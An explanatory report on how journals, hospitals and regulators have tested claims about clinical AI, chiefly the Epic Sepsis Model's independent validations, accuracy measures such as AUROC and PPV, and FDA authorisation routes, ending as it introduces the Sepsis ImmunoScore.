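# Evidence standards for clinical AI: how journals and regulators have answered claims about sepsis and cancer tools

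## How claims about clinical AI are tested, published and authorised

Clinical AI is software that learns patterns from the records or images of past patients and uses them to estimate something a clinician wants to know about a new one. Developers have built many of these tools for sepsis and cancer because doctors believe that catching either condition earlier saves lives, and because hospitals already hold the necessary data: vital signs and laboratory results for sepsis, scans and photographs for cancer. Companies have sold the tools with claims about accuracy, faster treatment and sometimes lives saved. Researchers, journals and regulators have then had to work out how much of each claim was true, often after hospitals had installed the software.

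### Sepsis, and when it starts

*The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) defines sepsis as "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection". Clinicians measure organ dysfunction with the SOFA score, which grades six organ systems from 0 to 4. A patient with an infection has sepsis if the score rises by two points or more, and the risk of dying in hospital is then above 10%. In septic shock, when blood pressure stays low and the patient needs drugs to support it, the risk is above 40%.

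Sepsis treatment starts with antibiotics and fluids. The usual evidence for giving them quickly comes from New York State, which in 2013 began requiring hospitals to follow sepsis protocols. *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (2017) covers 49,331 patients at 149 of those hospitals. Each extra hour before antibiotics was associated with 4% higher odds of dying in hospital. At that rate, a patient with a 20% risk of death would have a risk of about 20.6% after an hour's delay and about 24% after six hours. The study was observational, and the patients who waited longer may have differed in ways that statistical adjustment only partly removes.

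The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which writes the international treatment guidelines, now bases the deadline for antibiotics on how likely sepsis is. Patients with probable sepsis or possible shock should get antibiotics immediately, ideally within an hour. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, the panel suggests a quick investigation first, then antibiotics within three hours if concern persists. If infection is unlikely, it suggests holding off on antibiotics and monitoring the patient. The panel rated the evidence for all of these timings as very low certainty. These timings give a warning tool a few hours in which to be useful, and a false warning may lead staff to give antibiotics to someone who does not need them.

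Sepsis has no gold-standard test, as Singer and colleagues acknowledged, so nobody can say exactly when it begins. Researchers instead choose an event in the medical record as "time zero", and they choose different events. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three definitions to the same 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the northeastern United States. Under Sepsis-3, which most researchers use, time zero was when staff took a culture or gave antibiotics, and 5,832 visits counted as sepsis. Under SEP-1, the measure on which Medicare makes hospitals report, time zero was when a patient had at least two signs of inflammation together with organ dysfunction, and 2,366 visits counted. Under the Adult Sepsis Event, a surveillance definition from the Centers for Disease Control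 and Prevention, 3,881 visits counted. The median time from arrival to time zero ranged from 1.7 hours under the surveillance definition to 5.8 hours under SEP-1.

Some of these definitions of time zero are circular because they rely on a doctor already suspecting an infection. If time zero is when the doctor orders a culture, a tool that alerts ten minutes earlier adds very little. One response is to set time zero slightly earlier. *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* sets it 15 minutes before the first order for a culture or an antimicrobial drug.

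### Cancer screening and the second reader

Population screening tests people who feel well. A health service invites everyone in an age band for a test at fixed intervals. For breast cancer, it commonly invites women aged about 50 to 69 to have a mammogram (a breast X-ray) every two or three years. Usually fewer than ten in every thousand women who attend are found to have cancer, so nearly all the mammograms a screening radiologist reads are normal.

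In much of Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If they disagree, they confer or a third colleague decides. If suspicion remains, the screening service recalls the woman for more images and perhaps a biopsy. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads alone. Double reading tends to find more cancers, but it takes a second specialist's time for every normal mammogram, and many countries are short of radiologists. Much of the commercial case for breast AI is that it could do one of the two readings.

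A screening tool that finds more cancers does not necessarily help patients. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and finding more of them leads to extra surgery and radiotherapy without lengthening lives. Researchers therefore also count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening result and before the next round. If a new way of reading scans catches dangerous tumours earlier, interval cancers should fall. A fall in deaths would be stronger evidence, but measuring it takes very large trials and a decade or more.

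### What the accuracy figures mean

A prediction model typically gives each patient a score, and the software raises an alert when the score is above a chosen cut-off. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the tool does not flag. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises this trade-off across all possible cut-offs. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

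Companies and researchers like to lead with the AUROC. It says little about what to do with an alert, and Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, warn radiologists that a change in it has little direct clinical meaning. A nurse who sees an alert wants to know how likely it is that this patient is ill. That is the positive predictive value, or PPV: the share of flagged patients who have the condition. It depends heavily on prevalence, meaning how common the condition is among the people the tool is watching:

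PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If a tool with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity were used on 1,000 hospital patients, 50 of whom had sepsis, it would flag 30 of the 50 and miss 20. It would also wrongly flag 10% of the 950 patients without sepsis, which is 95. Staff would get 125 alerts, 30 of them correct, for a positive predictive value (PPV) of 24%. If only 10 in 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same tool would raise 6 true alerts and 99 false ones, and its PPV would drop to about 6%.

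| Patients with the condition, per 1,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Missed cases | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 50 | 200 | 86% |
| 50 | 30 | 95 | 20 | 24% |
| 10 | 6 | 99 | 4 | 6% |

Klontzas and colleagues note that studies which companies submit for regulatory approval commonly have a prevalence of around 50%, as in the top row, mainly because that keeps the sample size manageable. A PPV from such a study is nearly meaningless for a screening programme. Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the tool classifies correctly, is also misleading. With 50 cases in 1,000 patients, the example tool classifies 885 correctly, while software that never raised an alert would classify 950 correctly.

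AUROC does not depend on prevalence, but it depends on which patients are included. The model Dutta and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.89 over all visits under Sepsis-3, and 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. About two thirds of the visits were emergency visits that ended without admission, and these raise the AUROC because it is easy to rank a patient with a sprained ankle below one with pneumonia. The 0.75 is closer to the problem a ward doctor faces.

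The choice of definition matters about as much. The same model reached 0.94 under SEP-1 and 0.85 under the Adult Sepsis Event. Its PPV was still only 6.8% under SEP-1, against 11.4% under Sepsis-3, because fewer patients met the SEP-1 criteria. In *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, the best of several models under one onset rule had a lower AUROC than the worst under another. So a gap between two published sepsis tools may come entirely from different onset rules.

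Alert burden is the number of alerts that staff must deal with, most of which may be false. In the Mass General Brigham data, 21.2% of all visits scored above the cut-off that best balanced sensitivity and specificity. That is roughly 250 visits a day across nine hospitals, about 220 of them false alarms, so staff would have to assess nearly nine patients for each true case. At that cut-off, the model detected 82% of sepsis cases, a median of 3.4 hours before time zero (for a quarter of them, less than an hour before). These figures count each visit once, but the model produced a new score every 15 minutes. Software that sent an alert each time a patient's score stayed above the cut-off would interrupt staff far more often, and people who get many false alarms start to ignore them.

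### The ladder of evidence

The easiest evidence to produce is the developer's own test. The developer trains a model on data from some past patients and tests it on data from others. A good result shows that the model has found a real pattern in that data set, but not that the pattern holds in a hospital with different scanners, patients and record-keeping. The developer also chooses the patients, the definition of the condition and the cut-off, and usually has something to sell or publish.

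External validation takes the finished model to patients from places or periods that the developer did not use, ideally in the hands of researchers with no stake in the answer. It exposes models that have learned the quirks of one institution. Most such tests run over old records, though, and old records are tidier than live ones. They may also contain traces of a doctor's suspicion. A model that scores a patient highly because someone has just ordered a lactate test, a common step when doctors suspect sepsis, has mostly predicted the doctor. Dutta and colleagues looked for this effect by discarding every score after the first lactate order, and the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. (Discarding scores after the first blood culture or antibiotic order made no difference, and precision went up after the lactate restriction, so they concluded that the model held up reasonably well.)

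In a silent evaluation, the model scores live patients as they arrive but clinicians do not see the scores. This does not affect patients' care and can uncover failures that tests on archived data would miss. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model built at a Toronto children's hospital to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on held-back data but 0.50 when the team ran it silently on new patients, and at the chosen cut-off it flagged every kidney as needing surgery. The new patients were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but correcting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the team converted the new images to JPEG, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. In a second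 silent trial on fresh patients, it was 0.91.

Silent evaluation practices vary a good deal. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), researchers who reviewed silent trials worldwide found no formal guidelines for running them, and some of the trials measured things of no clinical use. Even a flawless silent trial cannot show whether a correct alert would have changed anything, because nobody sees the output or acts on it.

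A prospective study in which clinicians see the tool's scores can record whether they respond, how often they override it, and whether they come to trust it too much, which researchers call automation bias. Silent evaluations are also planned before the patients arrive, but they can't measure these responses because staff don't see the scores. Hospitals often study a live tool by comparing results before and after its introduction, which can easily mislead. If an alert makes staff more watchful, they may record milder cases as sepsis, and the death rate among recorded sepsis patients would then fall even if the alert saved nobody. Dutta and colleagues make this objection to a before-and-after study that reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced an alert.

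A randomised trial addresses the problem by randomly assigning which patients, wards or screening participants get the AI. Any difference too large to be explained by chance must then come from the tool. Some trials aim to show that the tool improves on current care. Others test for non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. This design suits tools whose selling point is saved labour.

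A randomised trial of clinical AI can succeed on its main measure without showing that patients benefit. Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found 86 trials, of which 70 (81%) reported a positive result on their main measure. Many of those measures were diagnostic accuracy, as *Benefits and harms associated with the use of AI-related algorithmic decision-making systems* points out, and failed trials are less likely to be published. Outcome evidence, which concerns what happens to patients, such as deaths or late-stage cancers, is much scarcer. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, concludes that these systems demonstrably change what clinicians do, but that the evidence that they change what happens to patients is considerably thinner.

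There is a reasonable case against requiring a randomised trial of every clinical AI tool. Trials are expensive, and a vendor may have replaced the software by the time the results are published. *AI as an intervention* cites the expense in arguing for getting more out of silent trials first. Tools also need monitoring after a good trial. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, makes continued surveillance the last stage, after the randomised trial, because patients and practice change while the model stays the same. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports limited evidence on how hospitals monitor and retire models.

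### Three routes to the American market

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software in the United States if the software meets the legal definition of a device. In 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed some clinical decision support (software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient) from that definition, broadly where the clinician can check the basis of a recommendation and need not rely mainly on it. Exempt software goes to market without FDA review. The developer first judges whether its product qualifies, and the agency can disagree later. The FDA also practises enforcement discretion, stating that it will not apply its requirements to some products that legally fall under them. It last revised its guidance on both policies in January 2026. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a law firm's briefing,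 treats the revision as incremental.

Most moderate-risk devices that need review go through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the device law. The company must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. The new product must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. For software that reads images, the supporting data may come from a test on stored scans. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, so a product can be cleared through a long chain of comparisons that includes no trial of patient outcomes.

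A new type of device has no predicate, so the law by default puts it in the highest risk class, which gets the most demanding review. If the device's risk is low or moderate, the company can request De Novo classification instead. The FDA then examines the device on its own merits and can set special controls, such as performance tests or label warnings, that later devices of the type must also meet. Once the FDA grants the request, competitors can use the product as a predicate, so the evidence behind the first product of a type matters more than the evidence behind any of its successors.

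### Who checks what

A journal's editors and reviewers judge whether a study's methods support its conclusions, and they may require authors to follow a reporting guideline, a checklist of what a paper must disclose. They don't decide whether a product can be sold, and the version studied may differ from the one on the market. The FDA judges one product for one stated use, as do its European and British counterparts under their own laws. Authorisation allows the product to be marketed, but it does not establish that a hospital would benefit from buying it or that a cheaper method would do worse.

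Payers, meaning Medicare, private insurers and national health services, decide whether to pay for a tool. In principle they compare its costs with its benefits, and health economists have established methods for this, but *Artificial intelligence needs better health systems to reduce inequalities* notes that suitable end-points for AI research still lack formal definition. Payers also affect demand indirectly. For example, a hospital that must report its sepsis care to Medicare under SEP-1 has a reason to want a sepsis alert, whatever the evidence for it.

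Of the four, only the hospital knows its own patients. Klontzas and colleagues call the present arrangement "buyer beware" and advise hospitals to test every tool on local data, whatever approval it has. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists seven questions for clinicians, and the first is probably the most useful: what decision does the tool change? If nobody can name the action that should follow an alert, the hospital has no reason to switch the tool on. Mass General Brigham ran its silent test before it considered clinical use, which is the right order. Smaller hospitals may lack the staff to do the same and may be tempted to treat a published paper or an FDA clearance as a substitute for local testing.

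### Hype and premature adoption

Hype here means a claim stronger than its evidence, whatever the motive and whether or not the claim turns out to be true. A company that says its software "detects sepsis early" based on a test on its own archived records is engaging in hype, because that test cannot show that the warnings come early enough to help, or that the software would give them at other hospitals. The company could say without hype that its model had an AUROC of 0.85 on held-back data from three hospitals.

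Premature adoption is routine clinical use before there is evidence suited to the tool's risk and purpose. Software that moves suspicious scans to the top of a queue can do only limited harm if a radiologist still reads every scan, so a silent evaluation followed by careful monitoring may be enough. Software that replaces one of two readers, or tells a patient that a mole is harmless, can cause a missed cancer, so it needs a comparison with the care it replaces. A hospital that turns on a sepsis alert after seeing only the vendor's AUROC has adopted it prematurely, even if the alert later proves to work well, because nobody there could have known that it would.

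## The Epic Sepsis Model and its independent tests

Epic Systems sells software for keeping patient records. About 56% of American hospitals and health systems used it in 2021, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The records already hold the vital signs, laboratory results and orders that a sepsis model needs, so Epic could build one model and offer it to every customer within the same software. A hospital only had to license the model, choose a cut-off and turn it on.

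### How the model spread

Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model is a penalised logistic regression. It takes data from a patient's record, such as age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and procedures, multiplies each by a fixed weight, and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The penalty keeps the weights small, so that the model relies less on chance patterns in the data. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic built the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Every hospital used the same weights. The software rescored each inpatient every 15 or 20 minutes and raised an alert when the score reached the hospital's cut-off, which Epic suggested setting between 5 and 8.

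UCHealth, a Colorado hospital group, licensed the model in 2017 and compared it with the early warning score its nurses already used. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) covered 8,206 hospitalisations and counted a stay as sepsis if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis, which 18% did. The Epic model had an AUROC of 0.73, against 0.62 for the older score. But the model's score reached the cut-off a median of seven hours after staff drew the patient's first lactate sample. The model did not run in UCHealth's emergency departments, which may account for some of the delay. One author worked for Epic, so the test was not independent.

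By mid-2021, 170 Epic customers with hundreds of hospitals between them were using the model, according to the company's count in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic kept the model's accuracy figures on a website for customers.

### The 2021 test at Michigan

In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* what they described as the first independent validation of the Epic Sepsis Model. They used the scores the model had computed for 27,697 adults over 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of those stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation. At 0.63, the model ranks a patient with sepsis below one without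 it 37 times in 100, while Epic's figures imply 17 to 24 times.

The researchers then applied a cut-off score of 6, which flagged 6,971 stays (18%). Sepsis occurred in only 843 of those, a PPV of 12%. The model missed the other 1,709 cases, 67% of the total. Of the 843 patients it caught, only 183 had not already received timely antibiotics, so the hospital would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late.

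### The dispute over onset

Singh blamed the labels in Epic's training data. The company had counted every case billed as sepsis, although billing practices differ between hospitals and departments. It had also set the time of onset as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. A model trained on these onset times learns to predict when clinicians will intervene.

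Suppose a patient's pulse and temperature start rising at 8 a.m. and the doctor orders antibiotics at noon. If onset is recorded as noon, the model trains on the hours when the doctor was becoming suspicious, and a score that rises at 11.45 counts as an early warning. If nobody recognises another patient's sepsis until the next day, the label comes a day late, although this is the kind of patient an alert could help most. The model's inputs also include medicines and procedures, so a worried doctor's order can itself raise the score.

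The Michigan team used a definition of sepsis closer to the ones Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use, and counted only scores from before onset. Singh said Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis, but that the company's definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

Results from other hospitals give his explanation some support. Those that tested version 1 against billing or diagnosis codes got results much closer to Epic's. The Colorado figure was 0.73, and a 2023 hospital study that Dutta and colleagues cite reported 0.83. Differences between these hospitals' patients and Michigan's may also have played a part, but the definition of sepsis probably explains a good deal of the gap.

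No definition of sepsis establishes when treatment should have begun. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read summaries of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Clinicians probably suspect sepsis sooner when reading a case summary for a survey than when looking after a full ward, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, a tool can score well at predicting Sepsis-3 onset but give its warning after a good doctor would have started treatment.

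### The editorial and Epic's reply

Habib, Lin and Grant (2021), in *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, the editorial that accompanied the study, argued that hospitals need external validation of proprietary models before using them widely, because a model that works in one place or period may fail in another. They wanted health systems to employ data scientists to do this, just as they already pay clinicians to adapt national guidelines to local patients. Version 1 is a fairly simple formula, but they said hospitals might be unable to check a more complex model. In that case, they said, developers would have to publish the model's performance, its variables and the settings in which it was tested, or share code and data on request.

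Epic told reporters that the researchers had used a "hypothetical configuration" with a low cut-off. The company said a cut-off of 6 might suit a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, while a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. But *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Michigan Medicine's operations committee had chosen 6 for the hospital's alerts. That cut-off is also within Epic's recommended range. A higher cut-off can't catch more cases, and at 6 the model was already missing two thirds of them. The choice of cut-off also doesn't affect the AUROC.

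The company also said that the model would probably have identified "183 patients who otherwise might have been missed". The researchers had cited the same 183 patients as evidence of how little the model added. Which reading is right depends on what it costs a hospital to assess the other 6,788 flagged stays, which neither side estimated.

Epic replied to criticism of the model's secrecy by saying that hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs on their own systems. That access helps customers who have the staff to test the model, but not researchers at hospitals that lack Epic's software or are still deciding whether to buy it.

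### The trial Epic cited

In September 2021 Epic (2021) publicised an independent study of its warning system that had found faster antibiotics and better outcomes. The study, a randomised trial in 2019 at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, is the best evidence in the model's favour. The software hid its alerts for 313 emergency patients, who got standard care. For the other 285, it displayed the alert in the record and sent a message to an emergency department pharmacist, who reviewed the chart and spoke to the doctor. If they suspected sepsis, the pharmacist hurried along the blood tests, antibiotics and fluids.

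Cheney reports in *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis in the Emergency Department* that patients in the alert group received antibiotics 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours in the control group. The alert group also had more days alive and out of hospital over the next 28 days, 24.1 against 22.5. The investigators saw no sign of antibiotic overuse.

Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, objected that other researchers had tested the score "in isolation", not as a hospital would use it. He has a point, because an alert of middling accuracy may still be useful if it prompts the right people to look at a patient. But the trial cannot separate the effect of the alert from that of the pharmacist. Part of the time saved came between the doctor's order and the delivery of the drug, and a more accurate prediction would not shorten that step. The trial also did not compare Epic's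 score with a simpler trigger, such as a rule based on vital signs, that might have brought the pharmacist in just as well. Days alive and out of hospital is a combined measure, so it can improve when patients go home sooner even if no more of them survive. The headline of Case Western Reserve University's *Early-warning system for sepsis shown to improve survival rates and cut hospital stays* (2021) went further than that measure can support.

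### Before anyone suspected sepsis

The 2021 Michigan test did not account for the fact that doctors often suspect sepsis and start testing for it before a patient meets the formal criteria. It counted a score that rose in that interval as a correct early prediction, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. To address this, Kamran and colleagues examined 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine from 2018 to 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and looked for the earliest sign that staff had begun to act: an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such a sign came before the patient met the criteria. They then evaluated the same model on the same patients three times, each time excluding more of the later scores.

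| Scores that counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of testing or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The middle row nearly reproduces the 2021 result. In the bottom row, the model does slightly worse than guessing, and its PPV of 5% is about what a hospital would get by flagging patients at random. The researchers attribute the drop to what they call label leakage. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024), Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspected that some of the health data the model relies on encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, "perhaps unintentionally".

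Removing only the scores that came after a blood culture order lowered the AUROC the most, to 0.53, while removing only those that came after an order for fluids left it at 0.61. Some of the fall may be because the record holds fewer results early in a stay, which would make prediction harder for any model. Even so, the score is no more helpful to a doctor who wants a warning before suspecting sepsis.

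In response, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, for *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that hospitals using the model had reduced the odds of sepsis mortality by 44% and given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. The 40-minute figure matches the Cleveland trial. The 44% figure comes from the before-and-after study, which identified sepsis patients from billing codes and which, as Dutta and colleagues objected, may have been counting milder cases.

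### Nine hospitals, one model

If version 1 reacts mostly to what doctors do and to how ill patients are, its accuracy should vary between hospitals even though its weights are the same at each one. Researchers at Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University and Washington University tested this on more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals in one network between January 2020 and June 2022. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. One explanation is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems.

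Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, obtained the figures for each hospital. At the two hospitals where about 12% of stays involved sepsis, the AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56. At the two where sepsis was rarest, at 4.0% and 4.8% of stays, it was 0.72 at both. The relationship between sepsis rate and AUROC was less consistent at the hospitals in between. One with a rate of 6.5% had an AUROC of 0.60, and another with 7.7% had 0.69.

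The researchers suggested that sepsis models may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients. But those hospitals have fewer sepsis cases, so most of their alerts would be false even with a better AUROC.

### Version 2

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, which builds many small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. It is trained using the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own patients, for which Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters. Local retraining partly addresses the concern about complex models raised in the 2021 editorial. It also means that hospitals may run different models, so a good result at one is weaker evidence for another.

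The team behind the largest test included researchers from both sides of the 2021 argument, among them Singh and Tarabichi. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, of which 7,401 met the Sepsis-3 criteria. Each health system first trained version 2 on its own records. Version 2 then triggered the alerts, while version 1 ran silently on the same patients. The researchers made their comparisons at whatever cut-off caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

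| Health system | AUROC | PPV at 60% sensitivity | Cut-off needed | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 20% | 35 | 20.0% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 25% | 37 | 9.8% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 29 | 15.4% |
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 14 | 30.1% |

Version 1 had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14% on these patients, and version 2 outperformed it at every site and cut-off. The comparison somewhat favours version 2, since only version 2 had been trained on local data. The clearest improvement over version 1 appeared when the researchers tested whether version 2 was relying on doctors' existing suspicion of sepsis. When they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, and correct alerts came a median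 of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order.

The last column of the table reflects the exclusion of some early cases. Version 2 gives unreliable scores in the first hour of a visit unless a complete blood count has come back, so Epic advises ignoring those scores. The researchers therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the 60% sensitivity there applies to the remaining 70%, and the model caught about 42% of the total. The same calculation gives 48% to 54% for the other three systems. The omission may matter less than it seems, because a patient can meet Sepsis-3 that early only if staff order cultures and antibiotics, and many of these patients were probably visibly ill on arrival.

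False alarms remain the main problem. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Over a whole hospital stay the figure was 4 to 8, which may be tolerable if an alert only adds a patient to a watch list. Because clinicians saw the alerts, an alert could have prompted the culture and antibiotics that then made the patient count as a sepsis case, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. The researchers thought this effect was small because sepsis rates did not change when version 2 replaced version 1. The study was not designed to show whether the alerts saved lives.

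Mass General Brigham's evaluation avoids that circularity because clinicians there never saw the scores. Dutta and colleagues trained version 2 on about 250,000 earlier encounters and ran it for almost six months in 2024. The AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition of sepsis. The median warning time was 4.5 hours under Medicare's definition and 1.4 hours under the surveillance definition.

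In the silent test, the model worked best in emergency departments. Its AUROC for predicting Sepsis-3 within eight hours was 0.90 there, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone has abnormal readings. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the best-balanced cut-off caught 69% of sepsis cases but flagged 36% of patients, and four in five of those alerts were false. No cut-off gave a PPV above 50%. In an analysis that weighed cases caught against false alarms, the model showed a benefit only when false alarms were assumed to do very little harm.

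In the two 2026 studies, keeping only the scores from before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC by 0.14 at Mass General Brigham but by at most 0.02 at Wong's four systems. The difference may not mean much, because hospitals vary in how readily they order the test and the two teams handled the later scores differently. But it leaves some doubt about how much version 2 still depends on clinicians already suspecting sepsis.

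Epic's own figures for version 2 are close to what Dutta and colleagues found. The researchers give the company's range as 0.84 to 0.88, slightly below their own result, and Epic's reported PPV of 14% to 20% at 60% sensitivity is in line with their 20%. For version 1, the company's range was far above the independent results.

Not every hospital will train the model locally. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 as Epic supplies it, running silently over 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. They used a cut-off of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation. When each stay was judged by the patient's highest score, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and raised about six false alerts for each true one. This suggests that much of the gain over version 1 comes from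 the new design and training labels, not only from local training.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that evaluating a model once per stay overstates its accuracy. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, while those with it stayed a median of 6.8 days, so the software had little time to raise a false alarm for many patients without sepsis. Nurses also see each alert as it comes, rather than a single result for the stay. When the researchers instead tested each hour whether a high score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and there were about 24 false alerts for each true one.

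The two larger studies also scored individual predictions and got much better results, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 over similar periods. This is probably partly because Tuttle and colleagues began two hours after admission and averaged their results by hour, which removes the easy contrast between new arrivals, who are more likely to develop sepsis soon, and patients who have been stable for days.

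The usual remedy for too many alerts is to silence a patient's alerts for several hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour silence would substantially reduce the number of alerts but would not make the remaining ones more likely to be correct. In the Boston data, the same rule lowered the AUROC to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues think early false alarms suppressed later, correct ones in patients who developed sepsis.

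### The meta-analysis, and who still runs version 1

Patel and colleagues pooled the 22 independent studies of Epic's prediction tools that had appeared up to August 2025. The studies covered sepsis, readmission, deterioration on the ward and other outcomes. No tool had a pooled AUROC above 0.79. The sepsis model's pooled AUROC was 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70, entirely below Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83.

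The sepsis figure should be read with care because it rests on only three studies, all of version 1. The nine-hospital study supplies 87% of the encounters. The other two come from Michigan Medicine and cover overlapping periods, so many of the same stays must appear in both. The hospital study that reported an AUROC of 0.83 against billing codes is not in the pool. Results also differ so much between hospitals that an average is a poor guide to any one hospital. Patel and colleagues accept this and advise hospitals to run Epic's models silently on their own patients before using them.

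Epic's spokesperson responded in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that the pooled studies mostly concerned first-generation models. The spokesperson said that the current sepsis model can adapt to each site and that researchers had validated it independently at four health systems, in results published in 2026. The company added that it already advises customers to validate and customise its tools. This is a fairer reply than the one Epic gave in 2021, since version 2 is better on every measure that Wong and colleagues compared. But the 2026 validation also found that most alerts were false, and the researchers advised hospitals to test the model themselves and plan for the alert burden.

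The reply also matters less to a hospital that has not upgraded. In May 2025, 125 organisations were running version 1 and 78 were running version 2, according to figures Epic gave Dutta and colleagues. By August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had version 2, while more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, according to Wong and colleagues. That was nearly three years after Epic released version 2 and four years after the first independent test.

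## Two sepsis tools that went through the FDA

Hospitals had already adopted Epic's model and other sepsis software without FDA review when the agency first authorised an AI sepsis tool in April 2024. That tool was the Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the Chicago company Prenosis. Two years later the FDA cleared a very different product, from Bayesian Health, as substantially equivalent to the ImmunoScore.

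### A score for patients already under suspicion

A doctor uses the ImmunoScore after ordering a blood culture for a patient who may have an infection. The software takes up to 22 values from the patient's record: age, six vital signs and 15 blood results. Two of the blood results, procalcitonin and C-reactive protein, rise with infection or inflammation. A random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees, turns the values into a probability that the patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. The software then assigns the patient to one of four risk bands.

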